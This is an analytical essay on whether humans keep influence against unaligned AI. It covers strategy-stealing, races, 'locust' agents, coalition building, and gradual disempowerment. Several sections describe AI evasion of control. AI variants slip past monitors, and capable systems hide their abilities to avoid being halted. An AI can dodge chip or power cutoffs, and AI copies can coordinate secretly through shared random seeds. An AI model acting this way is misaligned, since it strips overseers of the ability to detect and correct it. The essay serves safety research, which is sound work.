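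That is correct if people set aside a tenth of their wealth once and leave it to grow. If they instead reinvest a tenth of their income each year, the handicap compounds. Suppose wealth earns 10% a year. The AI reinvests everything, so its wealth grows by 10% a year, while humans spend nine-tenths of what they earn, so theirs grows by 1%. If humans start with 99 times as much wealth as the AI, it overtakes them in the 54th year.

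These figures are based on everyone saving at the same rate. If one person in ten saved everything and the other nine saved nothing, the savers would grow as fast as the AI and stay ahead of it by 9.9 to 1. Humans would keep about 91% of the influence, but only the savers would hold it.

Christiano suggests that a majority could offset some of the AI's advantage by taxing savers. In the example with yearly income, a tax taking nine percentage points of the AI's annual return would hold its growth to 1% and preserve the humans' lead. A general tax on saving would also fall on the people who care most about the future, and no tax works on wealth that the majority can't find or seize.

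Wei Dai thought Christiano had dismissed the problem too easily, because people might on reflection wish they had cared much more about the long term. If so, even a one-time advantage for the AI could deprive them of much of the universe's potential value. Even a drop in their share from 99% to 91% would be an enormous loss, given what they could have done with the difference. Christiano replied that he was worried about people who don't understand or care about the long-term future, and about AI giving them new opportunities to ruin it.

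Size could favour the majority. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* cited an argument that under super-exponential growth, where growth speeds up as an economy gets bigger, an actor that starts with more than half of all resources and doesn't trade would gain an ever larger share. Suppose percentage growth is proportional to the resources an actor reinvests. A united human coalition that reinvested a tenth of its 99% would at first grow 9.9 times as fast as the AI. If the 99 groups developed separately, each would grow only a tenth as fast as the AI, so the benefit depends on the groups pooling what they know.

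### Races that a deal can end

Carlsmith assumes that human workers will eventually be unable to compete with AI, but asks whether human values still could. He illustrates the difference with parents who hire a guard to protect their children. The guard does the work, but the parents' values direct it. Highly competitive AI systems might similarly work for people who could never do the work themselves.

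He then separates two problems that he thinks people often confuse. One is a race that leaves everyone worse off than some available alternative. The other is a failure of strategy-stealing, in which good values lose influence even if nobody wastes anything.

Carlsmith's main example of a race is settling the universe. Each side burns resources to get ahead, although all would prefer to go more slowly. Suppose two sides compete for 100 galaxies, and racing burns 40% of everything the racer reaches. If only one side races, it reaches all of them. The table shows how much one side has left, in galaxies.

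| This side | The other side holds back | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 50 | 0 |
| Races | 60 | 30 |

Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 30. A binding agreement to hold back would give each 50. A paperclip maximizer would sign it as readily as people would, because it can't make paperclips from galaxies burned in the race. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that better technology will make such agreements easier to keep.

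A decision by the AI company Anthropic illustrates how competition can weaken restraint. In February 2026, it revised its safety policy. As Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. (Carlsmith now works at Anthropic on the principles that guide its AI model, Claude, as Forethought's *Consciousness and competition* notes.)

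Anthropic's change fits the idea that a company can be cautious only when it is well ahead. But one case is weak evidence, and this one doesn't show what Anthropic would have lost by pausing or whether its rivals would have gained. The people who run Anthropic could also benefit from a joint agreement, so the company's behaviour is no guide to how a rival that wouldn't want one would act.

### Locusts

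Carlsmith uses "locusts" for agents that want to grow and consume resources as fast as possible, for no further purpose. He later regretted the name as biased and suggested "power maximizers" instead. A locust would burn a whole galaxy to travel 1% faster to the next one. A paperclip maximizer would be as unwilling to do this as people are.

A locust gains nothing from an agreement to hold back. In the race for 100 galaxies, holding back saves resources that people and paperclip maximizers want to use but the locust wants to burn. Setting a good example wouldn't help either, because the locust wouldn't follow it. If locusts also enjoy building weapons, people can't persuade them to end an arms race by pointing out how much both sides would save.

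People and a locust might still agree to divide the galaxies, with each side doing as it liked in its own territory. The locust would have a reason to cross the border whenever it could, so the agreement would last only if people could defend their side without using much of their resources.

Greenblatt put the chance that space conflict favours defence at about 80%, and concluded that leaving locusts entirely unrestrained would lose about 20% of the future's expected value. The discussion of Carlsmith's talk argues for defence on the grounds that places in space are far apart and reaching them takes a lot of resources. Whoever arrives first can use a small fraction of the local resources for defence, and an attacker would have to send far more. But the most efficient large structures might be easy targets because they can't dodge, and an attacker might be able to make stars explode or collapse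 into black holes.

The 80% is Greenblatt's own judgement, and another commenter complained that he hadn't explained it. Carlsmith said he was surprised by how confident people often tell him they are that defence will win in space. Even if they are right, defence favours whoever arrives first, so if people hold back at the start, locusts could already be defending most of the galaxies by the time they get there.

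A member of Carlsmith's audience pointed out that no locusts exist today and that the first ones may be only partly locust-like. Carlsmith replied that competition would still favour the more locust-like agents. An agent that values growth for its own sake may gain a slight advantage over one that values growth for what it makes possible. Repeated competition would then favour each further step in that direction, so this handicap compounds even if nobody sets out to create a locust.

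He allows that a world of locusts might have some value, since locusts would have to be highly intelligent to build spaceships and defeat rivals, and consciousness might come with that intelligence. He finds it harder to believe that beauty or kindness to the weak would survive. He also thinks there may be no single ranking of competitors, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. An unrestrained future might therefore keep changing instead of settling on one winning strategy.

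### The powers needed to restrain competitors

If people can't outgrow locusts or bargain with them, they would have to prevent anyone from creating them or keep them too small to matter. Carlsmith lists limits on settling space, reproduction, technological progress and military power as ways to do this. He compares such a policy to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

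A government with these powers would need great foresight, and would have to keep control through internal conflicts and changes in its own values. It might also suppress much that isn't dangerous. Carlsmith warns of totalitarian rule, and of a milder failure in which the authorities behave like an old guild or monopoly, growing incompetent while they keep newcomers out. He says people who support central control tend to imagine their favourite version of it but may get a much worse one.

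Another member of the audience asked what would happen if a civilisation that had restrained itself met aliens that hadn't. Carlsmith accepted that the restrained civilisation would lose, or at least have to join a wasteful arms race. He guessed that life is so rare that no aliens are close enough for this to matter.

Carlsmith concluded that the best futures would probably require considerable restraint on locust-like competitors, despite the dangers. Greenblatt agreed that people would need serious safeguards if space doesn't favour defence, or while they are unsure whether it does. If, as he estimated, unrestrained locusts would reduce the future's expected value by 20%, a control system that stopped them completely would be worth having only if its own chance of ruining the future were below 20%.

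## Coordination and the actions open only to a majority

Restraining a dangerous competitor requires many parties to act together. No single citizen can pass a law, hold a general strike or blockade a port, but a large enough group can do all of these. What a group can do therefore depends on whether its members can coordinate, as well as on what each can do alone. Taylor's block proof assumes that each block of humans can coordinate as well as the minority it copies.

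The ninth failure on Christiano's list is that humans may coordinate less well than AI systems. AI systems with explicit and similar goals could join forces easily, while people disagree about what they want and often can't state it exactly. Byrnes rejected the strategy-stealing assumption partly because humans quarrel.

### Returns to scale

Unity matters most when large groups gain more influence per unit of resources than small ones do. For example, a group that can afford only half a chip factory gets no chips. A discovery costs the same to make whether ten people or ten million will use it.

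One can model this by giving each group a weight equal to its size raised to some power m. A group's share of influence is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The economist Gordon Tullock used this formula in *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980) for contests in which people spend money to win a prize. There, size is the money a person spends and share is their chance of winning. Stergios Skaperdas, in *Contest Success Functions* (1996), derived the formula from a few general conditions, including that only the ratios between the contestants' efforts matter. If everyone doubles their spending, their chances of winning stay the same.

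Suppose m is 2 and an AI bloc with 1% of resources faces 990 human groups with 0.1% each. The AI's weight is 1 squared, or 1. Each human group's weight is 0.1 squared, or 0.01, so together they have 9.9. The AI gets 1/10.9 of the influence, or about 9%. The table shows the AI's share of influence for other values of m and other divisions of the same human resources.

| Weight of a group | AI's share against 990 groups of 0.1% | Against 99 groups of 1% | Against one bloc of 99% |
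|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of its size | 0.3% | 1% | 9% |
| Its size | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Its size squared | 9% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Its size cubed | 50% | 1% | 0.0001% |

These figures are only an illustration, because nobody has measured the exponent for influence over the long-run future. The problem doesn't appear in Christiano's example of 99 groups (middle column) because each group is exactly as large as the AI, so returns to scale favour neither side.

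The AI gets 9% of the influence only because it is united. If ten AI systems with different goals split the same 1% of resources, they would get 1% of the influence between them. People don't need to be fully united to prevent the AI's gain, since two rival human blocs with 49.5% of resources each would leave the AI with about 0.02% of the influence. When m is 2 and the human blocs are equal in size, the AI gets more than 1% of the influence only if each bloc has fewer resources than the AI.

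In the top row, large groups are less efficient than small ones, and a single human bloc does worst. But a united coalition could let its members work separately. Splitting up is usually easier than joining together, so increasing returns are the greater danger for people who start out divided.

### Joining forces without sharing values

Groups with different values can still combine. Christiano suggests they could hold a lottery, divide the proceeds, vote, or delegate decisions to someone who acts for them all.

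In a lottery, the 990 groups would pool their resources and draw one group at random to decide how to use everything the pool wins. When influence grows with the square of size, each group working alone gets about 0.092%. The pool gets 99.99%, so a one-in-990 chance of controlling it gives each group an expected share of 0.101%, about a tenth more than it would get alone. But 989 of the groups end up with nothing, so a group that prefers a small certain share to a tiny chance of controlling the pool may refuse.

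Dividing the proceeds gives each group its 0.101% for certain. This works for things that can be divided, such as money or galaxies, but not for a decision about whether to permit a technology that might kill everyone. The groups would have to vote on that decision, and the losers would have to accept the result.

Delegating to one trusted agent would reduce the amount of negotiation. Among 990 groups, 489,555 pairs might have to reach an agreement, whereas a single agent could deal with each group in turn. But if that agent were an AI system that turned out to be unaligned, the humans could lose all 99% at once.

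Increasing returns would also help hold a coalition together. Suppose 989 groups have already joined and the last one stays out. It gets about 0.0001% of the influence, a thousandth of what an equal share in the coalition would bring. This discourages members from leaving, but it also means the coalition could offer latecomers much less than an equal share. Fearing this, small groups might refuse to give up their independence.

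If people were feuding, an AI could trade its support for influence. In the example with two human blocs of 49.5%, if the AI acts alone, it gets only 0.02% of the influence and each bloc gets almost exactly half. If the AI joins one of the blocs, the alliance gets 51%. That bloc could give the AI nearly 1% and still have more than it would without the alliance. The AI's prospects therefore depend on whether the two blocs fear each other more than they fear the AI.

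### What shared randomness is worth

Even two players who want the same thing can do more if they can plan together. Suppose each chooses between two moves. If they share random draws, they can assign any probabilities to the four combinations of moves, which gives them three numbers to choose, since the four must add up to one. If they randomise separately, they can choose only two, one probability each. With ten players, the figures are 1,023 and ten. Sharing random draws lets the players always make the same move while keeping that move unpredictable, which they can't do by randomising separately.

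Buck and colleagues show that the value of these policies ranges from very large to almost nothing. In one version of three-player rock-paper-scissors, a player who fails to match the other two pays 1 to each of them. Two partners who share random draws can take an average of 4/3 per round from the third player. Without shared draws, they can't force the third player to lose anything.

The difference is far smaller in Guts, a simple form of poker. Each of three players puts one unit into the pot and receives a random number between 0 and 1 as a hand. The players then decide at the same time whether to hold or drop. A player who holds alone takes the pot. If several hold, the one with the highest hand takes it, and every other holder puts in an amount equal to the pot.

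If all three play for themselves, each should hold on any hand above about 0.71, and they all average zero. Buck and colleagues proved that two partners who can't share random draws average no better than zero against a third player who responds as well as possible. Partners who share random draws can use them to choose between two plans. In about seven rounds out of eight, both hold on hands above 0.68. In the remaining round, one holds on every hand and the other holds only above 0.86. The third player then loses about 0.0056 units per round on average, or roughly half a percent of the opening stake.

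The partners have to keep each draw secret. If the third player knew which plan they had drawn, the advantage would disappear, because a player who knows both partners' limits can always at least break even. The partners also have to trust each other to share their winnings, because otherwise neither would hold on a hopeless hand and risk paying for a whole pot.

Shared draws also make good plans easier to find. In the version of rock-paper-scissors where the odd one out collects money, partners without shared draws who improve their plan by small adjustments may reach a gain of 4/9 per round and stop there, because no small change helps, although another plan would bring 1/2. With shared draws, some small change always improves a plan that is not already the best.

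Copies of one AI could share random draws without exchanging messages by running the same random-number program from the same starting value. The human coalition's AI systems could do the same. People would find it harder to get hundreds of groups to keep a plan secret and follow it when it was against their interests.

### What only a majority can do

Christiano ends his essay by pointing out that people who hold most of the resources can do better than copying an unaligned AI's strategy would allow. They can ban AI systems they don't trust, tax them, cut off their supplies or shut them down, whereas an AI with 1% of resources can't do the same to everyone else.

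This advantage can exist even when every individual can do the same things. In the game from Taylor's first theorem, every player chooses from the same numbers, yet any majority that acts together can take almost everything.

The European Union has a limited power of this kind. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models. It can require a company to restrict access to such a model in the EU, or to withdraw or recall it, and can fine a company that refuses. Companies that want European customers therefore have a strong reason to comply. The power is much less effective against a system running on stolen computers, which has no sales to lose, and it doesn't stop a company from offering the model elsewhere.

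How many people have to cooperate depends on the action. One large market can tax or exclude a product by itself, but cutting off an AI's computing power requires the cooperation of nearly everyone who owns chips. Suppose an unaligned AI has 1% of the world's chips and the owners of another 95% refuse to deal with it. It can still try to rent the remaining 4%, which would give it five times what it started with. When more owners join the ban, the AI has reason to offer more to those who haven't. As Mohseni argues, control of chips gives people leverage only if the suppliers don't undercut one another.

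Controlling an AI through its energy supply has similar limits. Power stations are large and hard to hide, which makes them easier to monitor than software. But a government would hesitate to switch off an AI if the only way to do it was to cut power to a whole city, and an AI with its own generators might keep running.

### Detection before it is too late

People can't shut down a system unless they know that it is dangerous. Mohseni uses a model of competing AI variants to show how good their detection has to be. An aligned variant leaves humans a share x of the resources, and a misaligned one leaves them nothing. Each variant grows in proportion to what it keeps. Monitors detect a misaligned variant with probability q and take away a fraction σ of its resources. On average, it therefore keeps 1 − σq, compared with 1 − x for an aligned variant. Misaligned variants spread if

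σq < x.

Suppose aligned variants leave humans a quarter of the resources. If monitors catch half of the misaligned variants and take 80% of what each caught variant has, the average penalty is 40%. This is more than the 25% that aligned variants give up, so the misaligned variants die out. If the monitors catch only 30%, the penalty falls to 24%, and the misaligned variants spread.

The danger is greater if the monitors are themselves AI systems from the same population. Mohseni assumes that misaligned monitors catch nothing, so detection gets worse as misaligned variants spread. If the detection rate starts at 50%, monitoring eliminates misaligned variants when they make up less than 37.5% of the population, but they take over when their share is larger. Mohseni therefore recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they watch.

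Monitors may also struggle to tell which systems are capable enough to worry about. In Mohseni's model, if people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, every highly capable system, aligned or not, hides its abilities as long as hiding them doesn't take too much effort and tests are unlikely to expose it. Discovering that a system has hidden an ability then doesn't help people judge whether it is aligned.

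Both results depend on simplifying assumptions. Real developers can inspect a system's internal workings and choose which models to copy, so an AI that keeps more resources doesn't automatically spread. But Mohseni counts a developer's decision to retire a model as a penalty, and a developer can retire only the models it controls.

### Levers that depend on human work

A majority might keep its legal powers but become unable to use them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this could happen without a sudden takeover or any plot among AI systems. On its account, economies and governments serve people reasonably well largely because they need people. People influence these institutions deliberately as voters and consumers, and also unintentionally, because the institutions depend on their work. Both kinds of influence weaken as machines replace people.

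About 60% of US national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. People can buy things mainly because employers pay them to work. If AI did the work, most people would lose that buying power unless governments redistributed money or people owned enough of the companies that profited.

Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about governments, which need citizens to pay taxes, staff the police and army, and run the courts. Soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, but an automated army might obey it. The table applies their argument to the actions open to a majority.

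| Action | What makes it possible now | What could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off chips or electricity | People run the factories, power stations and data centres | Robots take over that work |
| Taxing AI | Governments also have other sources of revenue | Governments come to rely on AI profits and avoid reducing them |
| Enforcing laws and property rights | Police, soldiers and judges can refuse unjust orders | AI systems do those jobs |
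| Agreeing to act | People can persuade one another, organise and protest | Governments or companies use AI to shape opinion and prevent protests |

The pressures reinforce one another. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend some of the money on lobbying for looser rules, which help it replace more workers. A country that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals. So people might see what is happening and still fail to stop it. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, an essay on the paper, argues that besides voting, striking or rebelling, people can stop turning up to do the work, but that this threat works only while someone needs them to do it.

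This is a different problem from the one the strategy-stealing assumption was meant to address. There may be no unaligned AI whose strategy people could copy. Even if each company's AI does what its managers ask, people in general can still lose influence. Aligning individual systems would therefore not be enough, as Kulveit and colleagues emphasise.

The loss could begin well before AI systems work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first compete against teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams' work is cheaper but reflects human values less faithfully, it may displace the work of people without assistants. Humans would still appear to hold 99% of resources, since no property would have changed hands, but that figure would overstate their influence.

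*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also distinguishes formal authority from real influence. A parliament could keep passing laws after AI systems had taken over every important decision. Under the paper's definition, people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it, so depending on AI or temporarily handing over control doesn't qualify. For a human majority, the test would be whether it could still switch the systems off and live without them.

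People might hope to live on what they own, with the law protecting their property. Mohseni replies that somebody has to enforce the law after people have lost their other leverage. If the enforcers are AI systems, people are safe only if those systems care about them or have built-in limits. If they are people who control AI systems, everyone else depends on how those people choose to treat them.

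### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026) thinks in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues underestimate resistance. In his view, their account includes many processes that make the problem worse but few that would slow it down, such as protests, strikes and new political movements. He expects people to react to what they think AI will do to them, perhaps before it happens.

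Jedlička points to the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Today's protests include strikes by film and television writers, hunger strikes and attempts to spoil AI training data. He also notes that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising than earlier workers were.

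The historical examples show that people resist, but they are weaker evidence that resistance succeeds. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of early machine-breaking were often short-lived. Governments also used human soldiers to put down those revolts, whereas Kulveit and colleagues worry about a government that could detect and stop a revolt without human soldiers. Much therefore depends on whether mass unemployment arrives before police forces and armies can do without people. If it does, protesters may still have enough leverage to change the rules.

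Resistance could also divide the human coalition. Jedlička imagines one bloc of people whose jobs and investments depend on AI and another of people who have lost their work or independence. In the earlier contest example, this split would give an AI two rival blocs willing to trade for its support.

He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union may be better able to protect displaced workers than the United States, while China's government has tighter control over how companies use AI. These differences make it less likely that people everywhere will lose their influence at the same time, and a country whose people kept theirs could show others what worked. But the differences also make a worldwide ban harder to agree on, and one country's restrictions might move the most dangerous systems to another.

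Other responses accept parts of the argument. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* agrees that cultures have so far had to keep people alive and productive, and that they would no longer have to if human labour became obsolete. A movement that harmed its own followers could then survive as long as AI systems kept spreading it.

If levers weaken over time, a majority should use them early. *Position* (2026) argues that governments should tax the use of AI before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. It compares a government funded by AI with rentier states, which get most of their income from resources such as oil and so depend less on their people's work. Its claim that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money has paid for high living standards. Those two countries better fit a narrower worry,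 that citizens can prosper but have little say in how their rulers govern.

Norway is a more hopeful case. It was already a democracy when it found oil in the 1960s, and it has remained one while saving much of the revenue in a public fund. But Norway's government still depends on its people's work and taxes, so its history can't show whether institutions built early would survive under a government that didn't.
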